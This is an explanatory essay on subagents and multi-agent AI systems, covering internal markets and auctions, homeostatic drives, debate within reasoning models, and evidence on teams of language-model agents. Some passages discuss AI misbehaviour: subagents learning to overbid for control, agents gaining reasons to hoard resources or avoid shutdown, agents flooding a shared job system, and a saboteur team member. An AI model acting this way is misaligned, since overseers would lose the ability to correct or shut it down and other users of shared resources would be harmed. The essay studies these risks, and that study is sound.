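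Another rule gives each learner *i* a share of control based on *V*ᵢ, its estimate of the total future reward from the present situation. Uchibe's system calculates the shares with softmax, as the workspace of Goyal and colleagues does. Each learner's score is *βV*ᵢ, where *β* sets how strongly the rule favours the highest estimate. If two learners have estimates of 2 and 1, their shares are 73 and 27 per cent with *β* = 1, but the first learner gets over 99 per cent with *β* = 5. Uchibe points out that early in training this can favour learners whose estimates happen to start high.

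Training does not reward these learners for exaggerating their values. Q-learning moves each learner's values towards the rewards it receives, whichever learner chose the action, so an inflated scale comes from the designer's choices or from poor early estimates. If training instead adjusts a subagent's bids to win it more control, the subagent can learn to overbid. One way to discourage this is to make it pay for control.

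### Markets inside one agent

*Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) describes the Hayek machine, a program in which small subagents buy and sell the right to act. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the rules of a later version. Each subagent is a short program with some money. At every step, it estimates the value of the situation it could bring about and bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and acts. It then collects any reward, along with the next winner's bid.

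Suppose three subagents solve a puzzle in turn. A pays 2 for the first move, B pays A 5 for the second, and C pays B 8 for the third and collects the reward of 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2. A and B don't receive the reward, but they earn money because they made the puzzle easier for the next subagent, which is one answer to the credit assignment problem. If B had bid 12 for a position it could sell for only 8, it would have lost 4, and a subagent that keeps doing this goes bankrupt. Rich subagents create slightly altered copies of themselves.

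Baum and Durdanovic tested the system on puzzles in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks and received a reward only at the end. It learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks up to 200 blocks high, while competing methods of the time solved stacks of at most 8. Its success depended heavily on the market's rules. When the researchers broke the rule that any money one subagent pays must go to another, the system learned to exploit any way of creating money and stopped solving hard puzzles. When they chose winners at random, in proportion to their bids, it never got beyond stacks of 6 blocks.

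A subagent that pays its own bid profits by bidding less than the position is worth to it. To remove this incentive, *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) used second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

In a single auction of this kind, a subagent can't do better than to bid exactly what winning is worth to it, whatever the others bid, because its bid decides whether it wins but not what it pays. Suppose winning is worth 9. If the best rival bid is 7, any bid above 7 wins and earns 9 − 7 = 2, so a bid of 20 earns no more than a bid of 9, and a bid of 6 earns nothing. If the best rival bid is 10, a bid of 9 loses and pays nothing, while a bid of 11 wins but pays 10 for something worth 9.

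This guarantee weakens when auctions follow one another. The winner's profit is then

reward + *γ* × (highest bid in the next auction) − (second-highest bid in this auction)

and so the value of winning depends on what later subagents will bid. If they bid too much or too little, an honest estimate of the resale price is no longer an honest estimate of what the action does for the whole system. Chang and colleagues proved that honest bidding is still a Nash equilibrium, which means that no subagent can gain by changing its bid alone as long as all the others are honest. For this to lead the whole system to good decisions, two more conditions have to hold.

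First, the market must conserve money. If the next two bids are 9 and 4, the seller receives 9 but the buyer pays only 4, and nobody pays the other 5. Overbidding then costs the buyer nothing and makes earlier positions look more valuable than they are, which creates a bubble. Chang and colleagues gave every subagent a clone that could do the same action. At the honest equilibrium, a subagent and its clone bid the same amount, so the two highest bids are equal and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

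The second condition is that learning reaches the honest equilibrium rather than a worse one. Suppose winning is worth 1 to one subagent and 2 to another, but they bid 100 and 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to pay 100 for something worth 2, so it has no reason to outbid the first, and the subagent that values winning less stays in control. Clones make this equilibrium harder to reach, because a subagent that bids carelessly during learning competes with a rival that has the same abilities. They don't remove it, since a clone would also have to pay 100 to win.

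In one experiment, on a chain of six positions with a reward only at the far end, systems without clones failed to learn the best route. The fastest learner combined clones with a rule that the seller receives only the second-highest bid, which keeps money constant even when clones' bids differ slightly. Another experiment switched the reward from one goal to another. The market adapted faster than a single learner choosing between the same ready-made skills, and fewer of its weights changed. Chang and colleagues call the smaller change in weights a suggestive explanation for the market's speed, and they leave open how such societies learn.

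*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Qu and colleagues, 2026) revives the Hayek machine with language models in place of short programs. The researchers created subagents by giving one language model different prompts. Each subagent has a fixed bid and a condition for when it may bid. A newcomer bids slightly more than its rivals, so it gets one chance to act before the market keeps or removes it. On a set of mathematics problems, subagents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.9 per cent for the same model without the limits. But 57.0 was apparently a best result, since a comparison of different settings gives a mean of 43.9 per cent for the original one. The researchers also added a generalist with access to every tool to a market of specialists in financial research. The generalist multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single subagent while the specialists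 kept growing.

Markets only partly solve the problem of scale. They punish a subagent that overstates how much reward it will bring in, but in all these systems the reward was already a single number. If one subagent's reward is food and another's is water, someone still has to decide how much money a sip is worth, and tripling that price would still favour water. *Selection processes for subagents* points out that a competitive market can reach very different equilibria depending on how wealth is initially distributed, and that in general no single set of preferences describes its behaviour. To predict such an agent, people would need to know its subagents' wealth as well as their goals.

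### When separately learned values combine badly

Adding up action values can lead to bad choices even if every learner's values are accurate and correctly scaled. Mahajan and Seymour show this for the summing rule that Dulberg and colleagues used. In their example, an agent makes two moves and wants two juices equally, so its true reward is the average of the two amounts. The separate learners' values average to 5 for going left and 5 for going right, so the agent is indifferent. But the highest reward it can actually get is 3.5 on the left and 4.5 on the right.

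The following amounts, chosen for illustration, produce the same numbers:

| First move | Second move | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | A | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left | B | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right | A | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Right | B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The Juice 1 learner gives left a value of 7, calculated as if A will follow. The Juice 2 learner gives it a value of 3, calculated as if B will follow. The average is 5, but the agent can't do both A and B. Each learner calculates values as if it will control every later move, so adding the two learners' values combines outcomes that can't both happen.

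The error grows as later steps become more important. The original grid world was a mild test of this weakness because its discount factor of 0.5 reduces a reward five steps away to about 3 per cent of its full value.

Alternatively, each learner can estimate its reward under the agent's actual choices. The values then add up correctly, but they change whenever priorities change. Mahajan and Seymour found that while such an agent pursued one juice, its estimate for the other deteriorated, so it was slow to switch back.

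They propose soft Q-learning, which subtracts a penalty when the agent departs from a default way of behaving. A number *τ* sets the size of the penalty. The method replaces the maximum in ordinary Q-learning with a smoother function, and it combines the learners' values by the rule

*Q* = *τ* log( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ exp(*Q*ᵢ/*τ*) )

where the weights *w*ᵢ are the current priorities and add up to 1. For a restricted class of problems, the combined values are exactly right. The reason is that exp(*Q*/*τ*) obeys a linear equation there, so a weighted sum of solutions is itself a solution. In the four-room grid, the agent's goal changed every 1,000 episodes, and soft Q-learning collected more reward than the other methods, largely because it could return quickly to a goal it had learned before.

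However, the combined values are right for a different reward, which the same formula produces from the separate rewards. Unless *τ* is large, this reward is close to the larger of the two rather than their average. Suppose the values in the food and water example came from soft Q-learning, with equal weights. At *τ* = 1, the three actions score 9.3, 8.3 and 6.6, so the agent goes for food. At *τ* = 10, they score 6.2, 5.5 and 6.5, so it chooses the compromise. A small *τ* suits an agent that can satisfy either need, but not one that must satisfy both. Mahajan and Seymour acknowledge that their rule doesn't optimise a weighted sum and can fit human behaviour poorly when people are trying to maximise such a sum. They also describe a version that adds values, but it is only nearly optimal.

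They write that the penalty gives the agent a "value on controllability", by which they mean how far the agent's own actions determine what happens to it, not whether people can control the agent.

### Would an agent that seeks enough be easier to correct?

Homeostasis keeps bodily variables such as temperature and blood sugar within a healthy range. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay on motivation in brains and machines, presents it as a model for safer AI for two reasons. First, an agent that needs only enough of something has less cause to gather resources and power than one that wants as much as possible. Second, brains show that a simple outside system can change what a complex learner pursues without retraining it. In one experiment, animals deprived of salt for the first time immediately sought salt water they had previously disliked.

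The drive formula gives some support to the first reason. At a level of 5 the agent has no deviation to reduce, and going up to 6 would give it a reward of −1, so it won't overeat. But the learner still maximises its total expected reward, which now depends on how reliably it stays at 5, so the formula doesn't limit how much food it tries to keep in reserve. If it has a 99 per cent chance of enough food tomorrow, a guarded store that raises the chance to 99.9 per cent is still worth having.

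This matters more the further ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value, so the agent has almost no reason to build up stores or resist a shutdown that far off. At 0.99, the same reward keeps 90 per cent of its value. The grid-world agent's short horizon would probably do more than its set-points to make it harmless.

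What the agent keeps stable also matters. *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) treats the response to injury as a form of homeostasis and extends the idea to robots that detect and adapt to their own faults. This is useful for a robot that works far from help, but it is a form of self-preservation. If the robot can foresee being switched off and its reward counts this as damage, it has a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent that regulates room temperature has no direct stake in its own survival, although it could also gain a reason to avoid shutdown if it learns that the room gets cold when it is off.

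The second reason, outside control, is stronger. If an agent learns its needs separately, people can raise or lower the weight of each one and see the behaviour change at once. The four-room experiment shows this working on a small scale. But people can only adjust needs that the agent has already learned, so new weights won't help if the right goal isn't among them. The agent in that experiment also could not change its own weights. Humans sometimes can, and the essay gives the example of people with bulimia, who satisfy some of the hunger signal by eating and then avoid most of the calories by vomiting. It adds that many people might remove their own homeostatic controls if they could, to feel pleasure that never fades. It calls the evidence for this kind of control in large systems speculative.

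One commenter on the essay thinks the salt experiment shows animals imagining how salt would taste. If so, it is not evidence that a simple learner can change its goals so easily. Another commenter objects to blending behaviours, since a driver torn between turning left and right should not steer between them. The summing rule avoids this mistake because it blends values and then takes one whole action, but it may choose the other turn at the next step. Preventing that requires some commitment to the first choice, such as the hysteresis that strong mutual inhibition provides. That commitment would also make the agent slower to respond when someone changes its weights.

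None of these experiments gave the agent a chance to resist correction. A direct test could add an off switch to the grid world, give the agent an action that disables it, and compare agents that seek enough with agents that seek the maximum across several discount factors.

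## Teams of language-model agents and the debates inside one model

Subagents with separate needs compete over what one body should do. Language-model agents in a team usually share a task, in the hope that several will solve it better than one could alone. Some researchers think a single model can benefit similarly from an internal debate.

### Voices in one model's reasoning

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that models trained to reason at length do well because they simulate a conversation between different perspectives. They gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Another language model then counted four signs of conversation in the written reasoning: questions followed by answers, switches of viewpoint, clashes between viewpoints,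 and reconciliations.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote much more conversationally than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, the researchers found that the share of texts with repeated questions and answers was 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1. The share with switches of viewpoint was 21 points higher, and the share with reconciliations was 19 points higher.

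The judge also estimated how many speakers each text contained, described their personalities and assigned every word to one of them. In one chemistry problem it found five speakers, including a sceptic who rechecked assumptions. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its speaker counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true counts. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

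All these debates had at least two speakers, so the test shows that the judge can tell people apart when several are present. It doesn't rule out that the judge would find several speakers in the notes of one person thinking aloud, since that person might also ask questions, object and have second thoughts.

Kim, Lai and colleagues next changed the activity inside a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into features, or patterns that tend to appear in particular contexts. From 32,768 features they chose one that appears with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", about two-thirds of the time in conversations. As the model wrote each token, they changed its activity by the rule

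*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *d*

where *h* is the activity in one layer of the network, *d* is the pattern for surprise, and *s* sets how strongly to add it.

The model then tried 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. It solved 27.1 per cent normally, 54.8 per cent with *s* = 10 and 23.8 per cent with *s* = −10. The added pattern also made the reasoning more conversational, and the model checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle.

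This is good evidence that the feature affects reasoning but weaker evidence that conversation does, because a mathematician working alone can make the same improvement by exclaiming "oh, that's wrong" and trying again. When the researchers added randomly chosen features, those linked to conversation raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than the others. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something more specific than conversation. The researchers also did not adjust the accuracy figures for the length of the reasoning, so longer reasoning may account for part of the gain.

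In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown by reinforcement learning. Nine-tenths of the reward depended on the right answer and one-tenth on the right format. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between viewpoints also became more common, although neither earned any reward. By step 120 the model was writing "we", and the judge identified two characters with different personalities.

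To test whether the conversational style itself helps, Kim, Lai and colleagues prepared two sets of example solutions to the same puzzles, one written as dialogues between two, three or four characters and the other as monologues. They trained small models on one set or the other before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of puzzles the models solved at different points during reinforcement learning.

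| | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11 | 5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40 | 18 |

The dialogues helped these models learn faster, though a Qwen model that saw no examples eventually caught up. But the dialogues and monologues may differ in more than the number of speakers. In the samples the researchers printed, the characters in the dialogue try something that fails and then correct it, while the monologue goes almost straight to the answer. The models may have learned to abandon bad attempts, which does not require two speakers. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many mistakes and corrections as the dialogues.

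### Whether the voices are agents

A model can write an argument between several people without containing several agents, just as a novelist can write a quarrel between two characters. A subagent would need its own goal, and these experiments don't show that any voice has one. The same weights produce every voice, and training rewards the final answer regardless of which voice it came from.

Kim, Lai and colleagues also looked for variety inside the model. When they added the pattern for surprise, the model activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, so the variety is not only in the judge's reading of the text. But this variety doesn't divide the model into agents, because a single writer describing a banker and then a physicist would presumably also draw on different knowledge for each.

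Better evidence would come from experiments like those of He and Wu, who swapped messages between modules to see what each contributed. A researcher could look for the part of the model that produces the sceptic, disable it, and see whether the other voices continue as before. If the sceptic's part also kept raising the same objection in new ways after its first attempt failed, calling it an agent would help to explain the result. Kim, Lai and colleagues do not claim to have shown this, and they take no position on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group.

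The difference matters when the voices are used as separate opinions. Each voice continues from everything the earlier voices wrote, so an early mistake can cause errors in all the later ones. Separate agents can at least start without access to one another's output.

### Votes, averages and shared mistakes

Suppose five agents vote on questions with two possible answers, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

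10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

The terms cover exactly three, four and five right answers, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which agents are right. Voting raises accuracy from 70 to about 84 per cent. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistakes, voting leaves accuracy at 70 per cent. If they act as copies on half the questions and independently on the rest, accuracy is about 77 per cent.

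A majority vote can be more accurate when agents tend to make mistakes on different questions than when their mistakes are independent. If each of the five agents gets three of ten questions wrong, they make 15 mistakes in all. The majority is wrong only where at least three agents make a mistake. If no question has more than two mistakes, the group gets all ten right. If five questions have three mistakes each, the group gets only five right, even though each agent is as accurate as before.

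Voting can also reduce accuracy. If five agents err independently and each is right only 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right about 32 per cent of the time.

When a team of language-model agents debates and then votes, its improvement may come from the vote. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (Das and Roy, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Choi and colleagues, which found that voting alone explained much of the gain usually credited to debate.

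Copies of the same language model are far from independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models. In one, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, the researchers asked agents to build something impressive, and over half built either a program that draws realistic images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have talked to one another.

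Shared habits can do more damage when agents draw on the same resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent doing this alone might have got its job through quickly. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories, and not all will be Claude models.

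Some teams combine numbers or rankings instead of votes. Suppose an expert's estimate is too high by 1, and four other members' estimates are each too high by 6. The average is too high by

(1 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 5 = 5.

The team would have done much better to use the expert's answer. But if two of the others had been too low by 6 instead of too high, the errors would have largely cancelled and the average would have been off by only 0.2, less than the expert's error. Averaging helps when members err in different directions, and it hurts when most of them share a mistake that one has avoided.

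### Teams that compromise with their experts

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of language-model agents make good use of an expert. Each team had four agents with no assigned roles. The agents first answered alone, then held four rounds of discussion and finally voted.

In one task, the team ranked 15 items by their value for survival after a crash landing on the Moon. The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. They measured error as the sum of each item's distance from its correct position. They also used a similar task about survival at sea, and one in which the team ranked candidates for student president. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's error when working alone.

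| | Expert not named | Expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

Naming the expert made little difference on the survival tasks, even though the researchers had optimised the prompts to make the other agents defer. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research that Pappu and colleagues cite.

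The transcripts suggest why the agents failed to do so. In one, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the team would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent praised these points and then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On the Moon and student-president tasks, teams whose members compromised more did worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The survival-at-sea task showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. These are correlations, so part of the pattern could come from experts who argued badly and so won less deference.

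Larger teams fell further behind their expert. The same happens in the averaging example. If the expert's error is 1 and every other member's is 6, the average error is 3.5 for a team of two, 4.75 for a team of four and about 5.4 for a team of eight. Diluting each member's influence can also protect a team. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member the worst possible answer and told it to sabotage the ranking, performance hardly fell.

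The researchers also tested teams of different models on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks, where the expert could change with every question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows the percentage of questions that at least one member got right.

| | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
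| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The losses of 6.3 to 41.1 per cent that Pappu and colleagues report come from comparing teams that did not know who the expert was with the last column. Their summary wrongly says that teams lost this much even when they did know. Teams that knew beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. Each benchmark has 100 questions, so several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

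The last column is also a harsh standard because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 68 per cent of the time, but nobody could tell which. The researchers needed the correct answers to work out who was best on each question, and a team at work would rarely have them. For everyday use, the fairest comparison is between teams that aren't told who is best and the best single model. These teams scored lower on all five benchmarks, although the difference was clear only in mathematics, and they used more computation.

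A team can do better if its best members have the most influence. In the averaging example, if the expert's answer counts for 80 per cent and the others share the rest, the error falls from 5 to 2. If one of the others has that weight instead, the error rises to 5.75. Das and Roy found this pattern in teams of models from four families. Differences between the models brought only modest and inconsistent gains. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers gave the better agents more influence, and it fell when they gave the worse agents more. The agents gave the most extra weight to a high-status source when its evidence was weak or wrong.

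Deferring to the majority is no safer. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that everyone knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one member knew favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, but groups of the other models tested did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups had enough information but failed to combine it.

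### What happens when one agent gets the same budget

Hao and colleagues tested their workspace team, BIGMAS, without giving the competing methods as much computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning. Their questions required several facts in sequence, such as finding an author, then the author's university, then the year it was founded. They compared one agent with five team designs:

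- agents that each take one step of a plan in order
- agents that work on separate parts at the same time
- agents with roles such as fact-finder and sceptic
- two agents that answer and then criticise each other
- agents that answer separately while a judge picks the best answer

Some teams did better than the single agent with a budget of 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. At 500 tokens, its average score was 39.0 per cent, compared with 38.0 for the two debaters and 37.6 for the agents that worked one after another. Google's Gemini models did not follow the requested budgets closely, so the control over computation was imperfect.

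Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. If *I* stands for the information that one thing carries about another, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

A message that summarizes a text can leave out clues but can't add any that the text lacks, so an ideal reader of the full text will do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But a real model may overlook a fact in the middle of a long document, while an agent that reads only a few pages may find it and pass it on. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long or cluttered text.

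In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a separate group at Google (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested teams on tasks in which agents use tools and react to the results. They ran 260 combinations of nine models, six benchmarks and five structures. One structure was a single agent, and the other four were teams. In an "independent" team, the agents never communicate and the system joins their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct exchange between agents. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over models.

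| | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 21 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Fixing software | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Making items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |

The teams' results ranged from 80.8 per cent better than the single agent's in finance to 70 per cent worse in Minecraft. The average over all teams and tasks was 0.3 per cent worse. Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on two other benchmarks, by 9.2 per cent in web searches and 5.6 per cent in office tasks.

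The execution records help explain the extremes. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did necessary work. A financial question, by contrast, divides naturally, so one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations.

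In finance, centralised teams beat the single agent by 28 points, and independent teams, whose agents did not communicate, beat it by 20. Dividing the search, or just collecting more material in the answer, therefore seems to have mattered more than coordination. The independent teams did poorly elsewhere, but this does not show that voting fails, because their agents never voted or compared answers.

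Kim, Gu and colleagues aimed to give every system the same budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. An equal budget would leave roughly 670, 170 and 110 tokens per turn respectively, so each agent in a hybrid team could reason only briefly on each turn. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, whose overall success rate was almost the same. By that measure, the teams must have used more tokens, so some of the gain in finance may come from extra computation.

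The study's best-known rule is that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This is plausible, because a good agent leaves less to improve while coordination still adds overhead. But the exact figure comes from dividing one estimated effect by another, and the first was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence that extra agents help less on easier tasks also weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. The results include exceptions to the rule as well. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already completed 63 per cent of office tasks, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent that completed only 34 per cent of command-line tasks.

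### Cooperating agents in a search for software flaws

Agents can easily divide the work of searching a large body of code for security flaws, and one agent's failure need not hold up the others. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all could use a shared forum and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which reported flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

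| | Cooperating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

The cooperating agents found over twelve times as many flaws with about four times the computation. They could also search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay within each project's core code. About half of the 266 flaws were outside that core. When Anthropic counted only flaws in the core, the two groups found comparable numbers per token.

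The large difference therefore comes mainly from extra computation and the freedom to choose where to look. Cooperation may have helped the agents use that freedom well, since they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such teams will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. The company could test this by letting independent agents search all the code with the same budget.

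The independent agents found 21 flaws, 12 of which were also among the other group's 266, so they added only nine. Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary because so few flaws appeared in both sets, but running both would have helped much less than that small overlap suggests.

Work that depends on other agents' work is harder to share. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. In teams of older models, agents changed the same files in conflicting ways, and much of their work never reached the finished game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and every team produced a bad game.

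### Synergy without better results

Luppi and colleagues found that negative connections increased synergy in models of the brain. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent chose a whole number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate or see one another's numbers, and they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

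The game is hard if everyone reacts the same way. Suppose the target is 250 and all ten agents guess 30, for a total of 300. They hear "too high" and all go down to 20, for a total of 200. They then hear "too low" and all return to 30. If five had stayed at 30 and five had gone down to 20, the group would have hit the target.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, with details such as an occupation and values. The last prompt combined a persona with an instruction to "think about what other agents might do".

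One of the tests for synergy used the score

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*ₖ,ₜ is how far agent *k*'s guess is from an equal share of the target. The score is positive if the group's error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, with each guess's predictive power measured separately and then added up. Riedl compared these scores with scores from data shuffled to break the links between agents or between rounds.

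Groups showed synergy with all three prompts, including the plain one. The evidence comes from the pattern across many groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed the usual significance test on this score, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance.

The prompts changed how the groups coordinated. Personas made the agents behave more differently from one another, and the instruction to think about others increased these differences. The combined guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. But three agents generally predicted it no better than the best two of them, so the prompt seems to have led pairs of agents to coordinate without creating a more complex form of synergy.

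Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Synergy alone did not predict success, although groups with both synergy and shared (redundant) information tended to do better. Shared information may help the agents aim for the same total, while synergy reflects the different contributions they need to reach it. Riedl estimated that the instruction to think about others improved results by increasing synergy, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

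The game also offers no evidence that a team is better than one agent, and Riedl does not claim that it does. A single agent choosing the total could find a target between 1 and 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the remaining range after each reply. Larger groups succeeded less often. The agents need synergy in this game because it divides a simple job among them and they cannot talk to each other.

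### Where the gains come from

Diversity can in principle improve a team, but the gains are hard to achieve. Adding a weaker model changes the mistakes a team makes, but also adds to them. The best evidence for the gains is that Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams could beat their strongest model when told which member to trust on each question, though not without that help. Kim, Gu and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models on web searches. Compared with teams made up only of the stronger model, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, and decentralised ones scored 2 points higher.

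Extra computation explains much of the rest of the advantage of teams. On multi-step questions, that advantage largely disappears when a single agent is allowed as much reasoning. Organisation helps when agents can work on parts of a task separately, as in financial research and probably in the search for software flaws. It does more harm than good when each step depends on the one before. The debates inside one model belong with computation and organisation, because they seem to help the model use its reasoning to check its work and try again.

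None of these gains depends on a resemblance to a brain. The voting calculation would be the same for people or thermometers, and dividing a search among agents works for the same reason as dividing it among people. A measure of synergy can apply to both brains and language models even if the two work differently.

Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, make a closer comparison with brains. They cite studies in which people with similar brain responses were more likely to be friends and cooperated better. To look for a parallel in language models, they measured how similarly 23 models represent the same texts and had them play eight games in 276 pairings, including some that paired a model with itself. In one game, one player gave a one-word hint and the other had to guess the secret word. The most similar pairs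 made about 66 per cent more correct guesses than the least similar. Similar pairs also cooperated better in games about money, but their stories and poems were less original.

These results resemble the findings in people, but the two need not share a mechanism. Two models that connect words in similar ways should guess each other's hints more easily. Consistent with this, Potter and colleagues found the strongest link with similarity in the models' early layers, and suggest that a shared understanding of words may be a central factor. So agents different enough to make different mistakes may also understand each other less well, a drawback of diversity that the voting calculation leaves out.

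## What holds the parts of a body or a society together, and what artificial agents have instead

Language-model agents that understand each other perfectly can still work against each other if they have different goals. Luppi and colleagues found competitive connections in every brain they modelled, but brain regions rarely work against each other, partly because their cells carry the same genes, live or die together, can't leave, and don't plan.

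Suppose one group of neurons drives an animal to eat, another drives it to flee, and each suppresses the other. If the animal keeps eating and a predator catches it, both groups die. Neither group carries genes that would spread at the other's expense, and neither can move to a safer animal. A neuron also can't work out that firing harder than its input justifies would make it win more often. People lack most of these safeguards against conflict, and so do many artificial agents.

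### Hamilton's rule for cells and siblings

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping another at a cost to oneself. It does so when

*r* × *b* > *c*.

The cost *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit *b* is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness *r* measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share a gene with the helper. It is 1 for identical twins and ½ for full siblings.

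The network software game from the first section fits this rule. Running correct software delays a player by 1 millisecond and saves the other player 3, whatever the other player does. If we count offspring instead of milliseconds, *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, so selection favours helping when *r* is above ⅓.

| | *r* | *r* × *b* | Does selection favour helping at a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of one body | 1 | 3 | Yes |
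| Full siblings | ½ | 1.5 | Yes |
| Half-siblings | ¼ | 0.75 | No |
| First cousins | ⅛ | 0.375 | No |

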